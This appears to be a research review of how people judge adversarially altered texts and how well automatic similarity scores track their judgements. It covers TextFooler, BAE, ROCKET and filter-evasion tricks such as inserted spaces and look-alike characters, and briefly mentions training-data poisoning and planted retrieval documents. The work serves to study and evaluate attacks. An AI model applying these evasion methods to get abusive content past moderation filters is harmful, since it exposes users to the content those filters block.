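For TextFooler, the 40-point gap between altered and original texts is close to the 38 points that Morris and colleagues found, and far wider than the gap in Tonni and colleagues' suspicion study. The two surveys with similar gaps both asked a yes-or-no question about equal numbers of altered and original texts.

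### Did a strict sentence threshold protect the label?

BAE's default sentence threshold is stricter than TextFooler's. TextAttack sets it at 0.936, which is BAE's intended 0.8 converted to account for a π missing from the TextFooler code that BAE is built on. This allows an angle of up to 11.5 degrees between the two sentence vectors if 0.936 is an angular similarity, or about 21 degrees if it is a cosine, compared with 28.6 degrees under TextFooler's default in TextAttack. Yet BAE's texts kept their label in only 55.4% of human judgements, compared with 85.9% for TextFooler's.

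The Kuleshov attack got 86.8% without a neural sentence encoder, although its defaults in TextAttack let it replace up to half the words.

The source of the replacement words fits the results better than the sentence threshold does. The four attacks that use counter-fitted vectors, which push antonyms apart, all scored above 84%, and the other five all scored below 75%. (The order among those four means little, because each figure rests on only 88 to 205 judgements.)

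The survey still compares whole attacks, which differ in how they search, how many words they change and which limits they apply, so it can't isolate the effect of the threshold. That would require running one attack at several thresholds and having comparable readers judge each batch. Morris and colleagues did this for judgements of meaning when they calibrated TextFooler, but they did not ask readers to label the texts.

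### Changing more words

Dyrmishi and colleagues also grouped the altered texts by the share of words changed, in steps of five percentage points up to 40%. Texts with more changes were more suspicious, less clear and further from the original meaning. But they found no correlation between the share of changed words and the share of texts that kept their label.

A likely reason is that the sentiment of a short review often depends on one word. Xu and colleagues tested this almost directly by running HotFlip on Yelp reviews of up to 50 words and allowing it to replace only one word in each. Readers said 44% of the altered reviews kept the original sentiment and 40% expressed the opposite, and they could not tell for the other 16%. Limiting the number of changed words can make an altered text less conspicuous, but preserving the label requires another limit.

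The link between the number of changed words and suspicion may come partly from the mix of attacks. FGA and IGA can change at most 20% of the words, so they supplied only lightly altered texts. They also had the two highest ratings for meaning, and FGA aroused the least suspicion. Lightly altered texts would therefore look better as a group even if the number of changes made no difference within any one attack.

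The mix also affects the scores of individual attacks. Of the 192 judgements participants made about the labels of TextFooler's texts, 121 were about texts with more than a quarter of their words changed. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler changed an average of 16.7% of the words when it attacked BERT on short film reviews. The survey therefore probably overstates how suspicious TextFooler's ordinary output is. Its validity figure is more reliable, because validity did not vary with the number of changes.

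### Two judges or a crowd

Most papers that introduce an attack consult far fewer people. Of the 15 that Dyrmishi and colleagues list, three had no human evaluation. Ten gave the number of participants, and eight of those had six or fewer. Jin and colleagues used two native speakers for each task, with 100 film reviews and 100 entailment examples. Small panels are still in use. For example, *Q-FAKER* (2025), which describes an attack that needs no access to the target model, reports ratings from four people.

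A hundred texts is a reasonable sample, but two judges are too few to show how much judgements depend on who is asked. In the larger survey, non-native speakers with professional English suspected 64.6% of the altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for people with limited English. The three groups hardly differed in their judgements of sentiment.

Jin and colleagues concluded from a small evaluation that people still classify TextFooler's output correctly. The larger, later survey supports this conclusion, since its figure of 85.9% is not significantly below the one for unaltered texts. But Jin and colleagues did not ask whether the texts looked computer-altered, so they could not have found the weakness that the later survey did.

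Xu and colleagues paid crowd workers, who had to answer at least 80% of control questions correctly, to judge 50 texts from each attack. Each attack was set to a strength that cut the classifier's accuracy from about 97% to about 75%. Unlike the survey of nine attacks, theirs let workers say they could not tell the sentiment.

| Texts | Same sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
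| Originals | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% |

TYC shifts the word vectors and then looks up the nearest real words. For its texts, readers chose each of the three answers almost equally often, as they would if they had picked at random. Xu and colleagues concluded that the attacks partly "cheat", since some fool the classifier by changing the text's sentiment.

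The same workers found 74% of TextFooler's texts natural to read, slightly more than the 72% for originals, despite a suspicion rate above 60%. Xu and colleagues let TextFooler change at most seven words, which may have kept the texts natural, and readers may not suspect a natural sentence until they are asked about computers.

### Counting only valid successes

The valid success rate counts only the successes that readers also accept:

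valid success rate = attack success rate × share of successful texts that readers accept.

Here "accept" means that readers give the text its original label.

Readers also make mistakes on unaltered texts, and those mistakes shouldn't be attributed to the attack. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90 out of 100 reviews, and readers give the original label to 80% of the altered texts and 90% of unaltered ones. The uncorrected valid success rate is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%.

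To correct it, let a be the readers' accuracy on unaltered texts, q the share of altered texts to which they give the original label, and p the share that are really valid. If every invalid text now clearly expresses the opposite sentiment, readers will give it the old label only by mistake, with probability 1 − a. Then

q = p · a + (1 − p)(1 − a), so p = (q − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1).

In the example, p = (0.80 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.875, and the valid success rate rises to 79%.

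But an alteration can also leave a text so muddled that readers guess. With two labels, they will then pick the original label half the time, and the formula becomes p = (q − 0.5) / (a − 0.5). That gives p = 0.75 and a valid success rate of 67.5%, which is below the uncorrected figure.

The next table applies both corrections to the survey of nine attacks.

| Attack | Kept the label | Corrected, if invalid texts reverse | Corrected, if readers guess |
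|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 96% | 93% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 82% | 64% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 57% | 14% |
| All nine | 71.9% | 78% | 56% |

The choice of correction hardly matters for TextFooler, but it matters a great deal for BAE, because a figure near 50% could mean either that about half the texts are valid and half reversed, or that most of them are unclear. A "cannot tell" option, like the one Xu and colleagues offered, would help separate the two cases. Both corrections assume that readers are as accurate on valid altered texts as on originals, which is doubtful when the wording is odd.

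### Human filtering in Adversarial GLUE

Benchmark builders can use human readers to remove bad examples. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) assembled a test set from the output of many attacks on five standard language tasks, including sentiment, entailment and duplicate questions. Automatic filters made most of the rejections before any person saw the texts, so the detailed figures don't support the claim in the abstract that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators.

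One automatic filter kept an example only if it fooled two other models besides the one it was made to fool, a test that a valid text can fail. Another filter rejected word-level alterations that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, and it was kept only if at least four of them chose the original label.

For word-level attacks on film reviews, the automatic filters removed 78% of the examples and the workers removed another 12%. The workers rejected about 53% of the examples that reached them, compared with between 58% and 71% on the other tasks.

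Some of these rejections would have happened without any attack. Qualified workers labelled 89.2% of unaltered film reviews correctly. If their mistakes were independent, at least four out of five workers would be right on 91% of reviews, so the rule would reject about 9% of unaltered reviews. On MNLI, one of the entailment tasks, accuracy was 80.4%, and the same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 25%. Both rates are well below those for altered texts, so the attacks clearly damaged the texts.

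Wang and colleagues also report a "curated" success rate, which counts only the examples that survive all the filters. It resembles a valid success rate but also falls when an attack's texts fail to fool other models. The table compares results on film reviews for TextFooler and for TextBugger, which mostly misspells words.

| | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Success before filtering | 95.4% | 88.1% |
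| Curated success | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Share rejected by workers, of texts that reached them | 63% | 22% |

The curated rates are almost equal, but the workers accepted TextBugger's examples about twice as often as TextFooler's. If readers would have accepted the texts removed by the automatic filters at the same rates, the valid success rates would be roughly 35% for TextFooler and 69% for TextBugger. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Readers would probably have accepted heavily altered texts less often. They might have accepted texts that fool only one model more often, since when a text fools three models, it is more likely that its true label has changed.

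### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Later surveys have moved from word swaps to whole rewrites by language models. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) tests a classifier that tries to tell invented stories from true ones. The researchers asked 244 people whether each story was realistic, given a short summary of the events. People judged the rewrites to be as realistic as the originals.

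*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of check to compare human attackers with Llama 3.3, an open language model. Each attacker had up to ten attempts to make a lie look true, or a truth look like a lie. Then 349 other people judged whether the statements followed realistically from three-sentence summaries. The model's rewrites were rated as highly as the originals, so the researchers kept them all. The human rewrites were rated lower, and the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated of 293.

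Readers could not have checked the label here, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what happened to the writer. They could only check the content against a three-sentence summary, so a rewrite that changed a date or name missing from the summary would pass.

The human attackers succeeded in about 52% of the remaining attempts. That figure excludes the 70 dropped attempts. A valid success rate would count them as failures and be about 40%. Llama succeeded in 90.6% of attempts to make lies look true but only 4.2% of attempts to make truths look like lies.

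This result is the opposite of an earlier one. In a 2021 experiment by Mozes and colleagues, as summarised by Pfründer and colleagues, people and programs swapped words to fool a sentiment classifier, and the people's texts were valid more often. Language models that rewrite whole statements seem to have removed that human advantage, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

Two other recent studies measured suspicion. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes an attack that plants documents for a question-answering system to find. Ten annotators with research experience rated a set of documents that included 150 planted and 150 ordinary ones. Their combined ratings flagged 14.7% of the planted documents (22) and 7.3% of the ordinary ones (11) as suspicious. The difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064), but the researchers rightly warn against taking this as proof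 that readers can't tell the two apart. With so few flagged documents, a real doubling could easily fall short of significance.

*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) covers attacks on language models that review scientific papers. The researchers told readers that a paper had been tampered with and asked them to find the altered paragraph. Even with this warning, readers had difficulty finding synonym swaps. In the survey of nine attacks, participants who knew how many words had changed found 52% of the changed words, but their texts were at most 50 words long, and a few odd words are easier to miss in a full paper.

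The three large surveys, with 244, 349 and 378 readers, all used English texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that languages with freer word order, or in which small changes of tone carry meaning, may have different weaknesses. A threshold that suits English readers may be wrong for readers of those languages.

### Do attackers need to hide their changes?

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) object to much of this effort. Someone who wants to post abuse on a website needs it to get past the filter and be understood, but doesn't care whether the tampering is visible. The paper therefore ranks fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries above keeping changes small and the text fluent.

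ROCKET is a deliberately crude attack built to imitate such attackers. It inserts spaces and stray characters into words, so that "foolish" becomes "foo lish", and adds harmless words such as "peace" at the start or end. It has access only to the filter's decisions, not its confidence scores. On a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time and TextFooler 10.4% under the same conditions. However, ROCKET got past the two spam filters only 1.1% and 6.5% of the time.

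Annotators then judged whether the altered texts still conveyed the harmful content, on a scale that ends at 2.

| Attack | Fake reviews | Toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 1.78 | 1.98 |
| TextFooler | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.45 | 0.35 |

ROCKET's toxic posts kept almost all their meaning, although the attack damaged the grammar more than rival attacks did. A strict limit on grammar or edit distance would have rejected many texts that a real abuser would be happy to send. TextFooler's replacements, which are meant to be hard to notice, often removed the insult.

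Dyrmishi and colleagues disagree, arguing that many harmful texts still have to work on people after they pass the filter. Fake news full of names that don't exist, for example, will not convince readers. Chen and colleagues partly agree, writing that spam and fake news get a better response when they are fluent. Both papers require the harmful meaning to survive, so they disagree mainly about suspicion and fluency. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that researchers should state which system and attacker they have in mind and justify their criteria on that basis.

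The share of adversarial texts an attacker can use depends on whether the texts must only keep their original label or must also escape suspicion. In the survey, 85.9% of TextFooler's texts kept their label and 38.5% escaped suspicion. An attacker who only needs the label to hold can use 85.9% of the texts. For an attacker who needs both, the share is at most 38.5%, and it could be as low as 24.4% if every text that lost its label escaped suspicion.

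Some researchers want to know how a model handles ordinary users' wording, or to produce extra training data, and have no attacker in mind. Chen and colleagues accept that small changes and good quality matter more for training data. A classifier that fails on "foo lish" has a security problem, but the failure is weak evidence of how it handles a normal paraphrase.

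## How well automatic scores agree with human ratings

Surveys take time and money, so most papers that introduce an attack still rely on automatic scores. *LBA*, from 2026, measures similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, as TextFooler did in 2019. It measures fluency with the perplexity of the language model GPT-2 and the increase in grammatical errors. These scores can replace human ratings only if the two agree.

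A score correlates with human ratings if it ranks texts in roughly the order people do. It is calibrated if the texts that pass its threshold are the ones people accept. In the invented example below, a text counts as accepted if its average human rating is at least 4 out of 5.

| Altered text | Average human rating | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| B | 4.2 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
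| C | 3.4 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| D | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement about order:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of texts and d is the difference between a text's two ranks. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Score X has a correlation of 1, but with a threshold of 0.85 it accepts all five texts, including the three that people reject. Score Y has a correlation of only 0.5, yet with a threshold of 0.96 it accepts exactly A and B.

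Moving X's threshold to 0.96 would fix the problem, but the designer needs human ratings to know that. The correlation between scores and ratings can't show where the threshold belongs, because adding 0.1 to every score leaves it unchanged. Some scores place a text people reject above one they accept, and no threshold can fix that.

### Three scores for altered French sentences

Michel and colleagues tested how well automatic scores correlate with human ratings on inputs to their translation systems. They took 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences, 300 from each of their three attacks, with equal numbers of pairs differing by one, two and three words. Raters scored each pair from 0 (the meaning is completely different, or one sentence is meaningless) to 5 (the meaning is essentially equal and both sentences are well formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third decided if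 they disagreed.

The researchers compared these ratings with chrF, the character-sequence score from their success criterion, and with two other scores from machine translation. BLEU counts shared sequences of whole words, and METEOR also matches word stems and synonyms. The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

| French pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
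|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| One word changed | 0.351 | 0.352 | 0.486 |
| Two words changed | 0.403 | 0.424 | 0.588 |
| Three words changed | 0.334 | 0.393 | 0.560 |
| Any replacement word allowed | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| Nearest-neighbour words only | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| Rearranged letters only | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |

chrF came first in every row. Its lead over METEOR was statistically significant for all 900 pairs and for each number of changed words, but not within any single attack. Even so, a correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings (0.586² = 0.34). For rearranged letters the figure is 15%.

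Two of the published examples suggest why chrF does badly on misspellings. "C'était en Juillet 1969" became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which any French reader would understand, but it scored 54 out of 100 on chrF. A longer sentence with three misspelt words scored 81. A typo changes a larger share of the character sequences in a short sentence than in a long one, but a reader would find it about equally harmless in either.

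In the study, 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. A threshold of 78 would therefore reject about one good alteration in ten, presumably including the sentence about July 1969. The figure doesn't show how many bad alterations would pass, which a designer also needs to know to choose a threshold.

The best score also depends on the language. When Michel and colleagues had people compare English translations with reference translations, METEOR's agreement with the human ratings (0.478) was not significantly worse than chrF's (0.497), probably because METEOR uses a list of English synonyms. The choice between the two scores can change which attack looks better. In Czech and German, the nearest-neighbour attack scored as closer to the original than the letter-rearranging attack under METEOR, but further from it under chrF.

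Newer scores don't clearly agree with human ratings any better. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), a study of texts altered to corrupt a model's training, compared human annotations of film-review sentences with scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder and from ParaScore, which was designed for paraphrases. Neither set of scores correlated strongly with the annotations. The method that altered the texts least usually got the highest automatic scores.

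### High correlation with a large error

*JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example of automatic scores that correlate well with human ratings but are badly calibrated. It studied simplified legal texts rather than adversarial ones, but the raters had a similar task, judging whether the rewritten sentence kept its legal meaning. Even ordinary synonyms can change that meaning. In Quebec law a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, so swapping "vehicle" and "automobile" could change what an insurance policy covers.

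The researchers had GPT-4 simplify 297 passages from French-language insurance forms. Five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplification preserved the legal meaning, and the researchers averaged their ratings. They rescaled several automatic scores to a 0–10 scale and compared them with these averages. BERTScore, the token-matching score that the GBDA attack uses as its similarity term, exceeded the average human rating in 82% of test cases. A limit based on BERTScore would therefore tend to let bad simplifications through.

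A second test added pairs of identical sentences, which should get the top score, and pairs of unrelated legal sentences, which should get zero.

| Test pairs | BERTScore's correlation with the target ratings | Root-mean-square error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifications only | 0.46 | 3.61 |
| With identical and unrelated pairs added | 0.94 | 5.09 |

The correlation doubled while the error grew. BERTScore places identical pairs above unrelated ones, and these easy cases dominate the correlation. But it gives unrelated sentences far too high a score. If the second test had equal numbers of the three kinds of pair, and BERTScore made no error on identical sentences, its typical error e on unrelated ones follows from

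√((3.61² + 0² + e²) / 3) = 5.09,

which gives e ≈ 8. BERTScore would then have rated unrelated sentences at about 8 out of 10.

Part of this error comes from the rescaling. A BERTScore of 0.8 multiplied by ten isn't equivalent to a lawyer's rating of 8, and a designer with enough ratings could fit a better conversion. But no conversion that keeps the scores in the same order would correct the ranking mistakes behind the correlation of 0.46. The comparison also puts BERTScore at a disadvantage, because the researchers ran an English version on French text.

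The human ratings were also inconsistent. The students' agreement on legal meaning had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the five students were much stricter than the others. On the simplifications, the researchers' own metric, a French language model trained on these ratings, had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings and an error of 1.72 points. They report that its score never exceeded the human rating, which is odd because errors of that size would normally fall both above and below it.

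### Grammar checkers and readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, on the altered texts from their survey of nine attacks. It found errors in 17.7% of the texts, whereas readers reported errors in 40.6%. The researchers conclude from this gap that a grammar checker can't replace people.

Those two percentages measure different things. LanguageTool counted texts that contain errors, while the 40.6% comes from readers who saw the original next to the altered text and said whether the alteration had introduced errors. Another figure from the survey, 38.9%, is more comparable to LanguageTool's. The researchers give it as the share of altered texts in which readers found errors when they saw the text alone. Using that figure narrows the gap only slightly, from 23 points to 21.

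A more serious doubt is whether the 38.9% has the right sign. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so a reader who answered "yes" had found no errors. If the researchers counted these answers as reports of errors, several strange results would make sense:

- Readers suspected 44.6% of the texts that supposedly had errors and 73.0% of those that supposedly had none.
- Readers seemed to find fewer errors as more words changed, while LanguageTool found more.
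- CLARE had the highest share of texts with errors (53.8%) but the lowest share with introduced errors (16.4%), and BERT-Attack had the reverse (23.7% and 55.4%). Across the nine attacks, the rank correlation between the two shares is −0.80.

Dyrmishi and colleagues take the first two results as evidence that people perceive grammar differently from how a program measures it. They also warn against comparing the two grammar questions, since readers answered them about different texts in different settings. But different settings would be more likely to weaken a correlation than to make it strongly negative.

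Under the reversed reading, one can estimate how many texts readers found ungrammatical. Readers suspected 60.33% of all altered texts, and 63.6% of those about whose grammar they were unsure. If n is the share they found ungrammatical, then

0.389 × 44.6 + n × 73.0 + (0.611 − n) × 63.6 = 60.33,

so n is about 0.44. That is close to the 40.6% from the side-by-side question, and it would widen the gap with LanguageTool to 26 points. The researchers have published the answers, so anyone could check how they coded them.

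Under either interpretation, LanguageTool flags fewer than half as many texts as readers do. Similarly, in Chiang and Lee's experiment, a grammar checker missed most of the wrong verb forms they had inserted in news sentences. A limit that relies on such a checker will probably let through many sentences that readers find ungrammatical. Even matching totals would not have shown agreement, because the checker and the readers could have flagged different texts.

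### An encoder that separates good from bad

Many sentence encoders learn partly by predicting which words or sentences appear together, so they can confuse opposites as ordinary word vectors do. *From Insight to Exploit* concludes that BERTScore and cosine similarity don't reflect the quality of adversarial texts, citing a related weakness, BERT's trouble with negation. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) introduces a replacement for the Universal Sentence Encoder and illustrates the difference with two changes to "This movie is so good".

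| Altered sentence | Universal Sentence Encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| This movie is so bad | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| This movie is so tasty | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The older encoder ranks the opposite slightly above the near-synonym. No threshold could make it accept "tasty" and reject "bad".

The new encoder combines seven small text classifiers trained on tasks such as telling positive from negative reviews, recognising emotions in tweets and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each classifier turns a sentence into a short vector, and the encoder averages the seven vectors. Words that indicate different labels should therefore be far apart, even if they appear in the same contexts. The similarity score is the cosine between two averaged vectors, with a threshold of 0.95.

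An earlier version of the work, Herel's *Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2022), measured calibration directly. Three people read pairs of original and altered texts, mostly from TextFooler, and judged whether both belonged in the same class, such as positive reviews. This tests validity rather than full meaning preservation, although the raters also rejected nonsense. Herel then counted how often each encoder, with its threshold, gave the same yes-or-no answer as the majority of raters. The Universal Sentence Encoder has two versions, a simple one that averages word vectors and a slower one that uses a transformer, the kind of network behind BERT.

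| Texts | Pairs | Universal Sentence Encoder, simple | Universal Sentence Encoder, transformer | New encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 220 | 57.7% | 60.4% | 65.9% |
| Offensive tweets | 121 | 53.7% | 62.8% | 64.4% |
| Hateful tweets | 224 | 54.9% | 54.9% | 71.4% |

Raters accepted roughly half the pairs, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right about half the time. The older encoder did not do much better. The new one was clearly better on hateful tweets, but on offensive tweets it got only two more pairs right than the transformer version.

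The comparison favours the new encoder in two ways. TextFooler had already filtered its output with the Universal Sentence Encoder, so the data lacked the obvious failures that this encoder can detect. Herel also based the threshold on the value that Morris and colleagues had recommended for a different encoder, and notes that another threshold might have given different results. The older encoder might have agreed with the raters more often with a threshold calibrated for it.

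The later paper used each score as TextFooler's sentence limit to attack classifiers built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Five people rated 100 successful texts from each run on whether they had a similar meaning to the original. A text passed if its average rating was at least 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 4. The table shows attack success before and after removing the texts that failed.

| Texts | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore | New encoder |
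|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% → 20.4% | 64.2% → 18.6% | 68.3% → 30.7% |
| Hateful tweets | 69.1% → 27.0% | 65.8% → 37.5% | 65.6% → 45.9% |
| Film reviews | 96.4% → 41.5% | 92.7% → 38.9% | 89.0% → 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% → 7.2% | 89.8% → 7.2% | 87.4% → 36.7% |

On Yelp, raters accepted only 8% of the texts that passed the Universal Sentence Encoder's limit. They accepted 42% of those that passed the new encoder's limit, but still rejected most of them. This was despite a lenient standard, since the pass mark was the midpoint of the similarity scale and raters were told to ignore typos and grammatical mistakes.

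Herel and colleagues credit the improvement to training on labelled data, but some of it may come from overlap between the training and test tasks. One of the seven classifiers was trained to separate positive from negative Yelp reviews, and another to do the same with film reviews. On those two datasets, the new limit works partly as a second sentiment classifier whose output the attack must not change, and the largest gain was on Yelp. But the new encoder also did better on hateful and offensive tweets, which none of the seven was trained to recognise. An encoder of this kind would probably catch "good" becoming "bad" more reliably than "soup" becoming "steak", because the second change rarely affects a label.

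### A competition in which the rankings reversed

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of InCrediblAE, a 2024 competition in which six teams tried to fool classifiers that detect misinformation. The teams attacked three classifiers in each of five domains, including propaganda, rumours and fact checking. The organisers ranked them by their average BODEGA score across all 15 combinations. This score multiplies attack success by semantic and character similarity. OpenFact won with 0.75, TextTrojaners came second with 0.71, and SINAI came last with 0.35.

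People then rated texts from one of the 15 combinations, which paired fact checking with a "surprise" classifier. This was a RoBERTa model that the organisers had trained on adversarial texts to make it harder to fool. The organisers drew 100 successful attacks at random from each team, giving 600 pairs of original and altered texts. A participant and an organiser each saw the pair with the differences highlighted and judged whether the altered text preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense. If they disagreed, a second organiser also judged the pair.

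The next table gives the automatic scores and the human ratings for this combination. The last column is a valid success rate, with meaning preservation as the test of validity.

| Team | Attack success | Semantic score | BODEGA score | Meaning preserved | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% | 0.07 |
| OpenFact | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% | 0.11 |
| TurQUaz | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% | 0.62 |
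| Palöri | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% | 0.14 |
| MMU_NLP | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% | 0.65 |
| SINAI | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% | 0.50 |

Ranking the teams by BODEGA score gives almost exactly the opposite order to ranking them by the share of texts that preserved the meaning, with a rank correlation of −0.94. For the semantic score alone, the correlation with that share is 0.09, so on this evidence the part of the formula meant to measure meaning is almost unrelated to how often teams preserved it.

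The figure of −0.94 comes from a slightly unfair comparison, because the BODEGA score also rewards success, while the human ratings leave out failures, and SINAI failed on half the texts. Valid success is a better comparison because it reflects both success and the human ratings. Its correlation with the BODEGA score is −0.71, which is still strongly negative, though with six teams a value that far from zero could easily arise by chance.

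The teams' methods explain most of the pattern. SINAI replaced characters with look-alikes, such as "l" with "1". MMU_NLP replaced characters or whole words, and TurQUaz mainly used look-alikes and spaces inserted inside words. OpenFact, TextTrojaners and Palöri had language models choose new words. OpenFact used CLARE for fact checking because it got better automatic scores than the alternatives. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, CLARE tied for last at preserving both label and meaning.

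In fact checking, a small change of wording, such as 1990 to 1991, can make a true claim false. Each item combines a claim with passages of evidence from Wikipedia and averages about 257 characters, so OpenFact's character score of 0.97 corresponds to about eight altered characters, or roughly one word. Because most of the text stays the same, an averaged similarity score stays high even if the claim's meaning has changed.

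### How far the reversal can be trusted

With only six teams, removing one can change the correlation substantially. Without SINAI, the semantic score's correlation with the human ratings drops from 0.09 to −0.60, and without TextTrojaners it rises to 0.40. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes the same problem in machine translation, where a few outlying systems can produce a high correlation. It also cites a translation competition in which correlations reached 0.9 across many systems but were much lower among only the best few.

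The BODEGA score's negative correlation is steadier, staying at −0.90 or below no matter which team is left out. But the three lowest human results (7%, 11% and 14%) are so close that their order could be due to chance. If the true order were the reverse, the correlation would be −0.60. The gap between these three teams and the other three is far too large to be due to chance.

The choice of classifier matters even more. Against an ordinary BERT classifier on the same fact-checking texts, SINAI succeeded 97% of the time and had the best BODEGA score of all the teams, 0.82. If people had rated the attacks on that classifier and still put the teams in the same order, the correlation would have been about −0.03, and the automatic and human rankings would have looked unrelated instead of opposed.

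The organisers chose fact checking because they considered it the hardest domain for automatic evaluation, so agreement would probably be better in the other four domains. A changed word matters less in a long partisan article than in a one-sentence claim. Under the raters' strict instructions, any changed name, year or place counted as a change of meaning. A false claim with a different year may still be false, so some rejected texts could have kept their correct label.

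Agreement between the first two raters was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Half of these raters came from competing teams and had an interest in the outcome, but an organiser also judged every pair and another settled disagreements. The CheckThat! Lab's released data contain 680 final labels instead of 600. The share of texts that preserved the meaning is almost the same in both cases (47% and 48%), so the extra labels are unlikely to affect the conclusions.

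SINAI's 99% rating is correct, but it follows almost automatically from the method, because swapping a letter for its look-alike doesn't change what a sentence means to a reader. The rating doesn't show that the texts would pass as normal. Przybyła and colleagues point out that readers may refuse to engage with a message whose letters have odd shapes. Neither the BODEGA score nor the raters' question measured this directly.

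### Why the high-scoring texts lost their meaning

The TextTrojaners team later reported, in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025), that raters judged 7% of its texts to have preserved the original meaning, 63% to have changed it and 30% to be nonsense.

Like BAE and CLARE, their attack uses a language model to find words that fit a gap in the sentence. It can also delete words. It keeps the versions that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label and repeats the process until it has several texts that fool the classifier, usually ten. It then returns the one with the highest score from BLEURT, the neural network used to compute BODEGA's semantic score.

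The replacements often fit the grammar but not the meaning. For example, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". Fazla and colleagues suspect that deletions caused many of the nonsensical texts. BLEURT could do little to prevent either fault because it only ranked texts that had already fooled the classifier, so the attack would have returned one of the ten even if all of them had lost the meaning.

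Across the team's 6,503 successful texts from all five domains, the attack repeatedly inserted the same words, including "facts" in 559 cases, "advertisement" in 488 and "nazis" in 137. The researchers think such words push the classifier towards one label or the other. A text that gains the word "advertisement" may fool the classifier because it resembles an advertisement, whatever its original message was.

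The researchers suggest restricting changes in part of speech, which might improve fluency but would do less to preserve meaning. In 44% of the 2,130 texts they analysed with a single replaced word, the replacement changed no part-of-speech tags. For example, swapping one year for another would always pass such a test, even though it changes the meaning.

The paper's abstract still describes the attack as preserving the semantic similarity of the original texts, a claim based on automatic scores. Fazla and colleagues also propose filtering replacements by similarity to the original. That filter would need a different score, or at least a much stricter threshold, because the team's texts in the rated combination averaged 0.84 on BLEURT.

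## Tests of whether similarity limits can be fooled

A similarity score can agree well with people on ordinary pairs of sentences and still work badly as a limit on an attack. This is because an attack generates its own pairs and keeps trying until one passes the limit, whereas a test of agreement uses pairs that somebody else has chosen.

Suppose a metric accepts every altered text that keeps the meaning and wrongly accepts 1% of those that don't. On 1,000 ordinary pairs, half of which keep the meaning, it accepts all 500 good pairs and about 5 bad ones. Now suppose an attack finds 1,000 altered texts that fool a classifier, but only two keep the meaning. The metric accepts those two and about ten of the others, so an attack that picks one of the twelve at random returns a bad text five times out of six. If none of the 1,000 keeps the meaning, the attack should fail, but the chance that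 the metric accepts at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, if its mistakes are independent. With 100 candidates, the chance is 63%.

Bad texts are also probably common among the candidates, since reversing a text's meaning is an easy way to flip a classifier's label.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested what happens when COMET is used to choose among translations. COMET is a neural metric that agrees with human ratings better than word-overlap scores do. In an earlier test, it had usually scored a correct translation higher than one with swapped numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich generated 100 candidate translations of each sentence and used a metric to pick the one most similar on average to the rest. When they used two versions of COMET, 7.2% and 16.6% of the numbers in the chosen translations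 were wrong, compared with 4.4% for BLEU and 4.6% for a variant of chrF. In one translation picked using COMET, a musician leaves a band in 1980 instead of 1970.

According to *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026), a larger pool of candidates generally improves translations but also gives the search more chances to exploit a metric's quirks.

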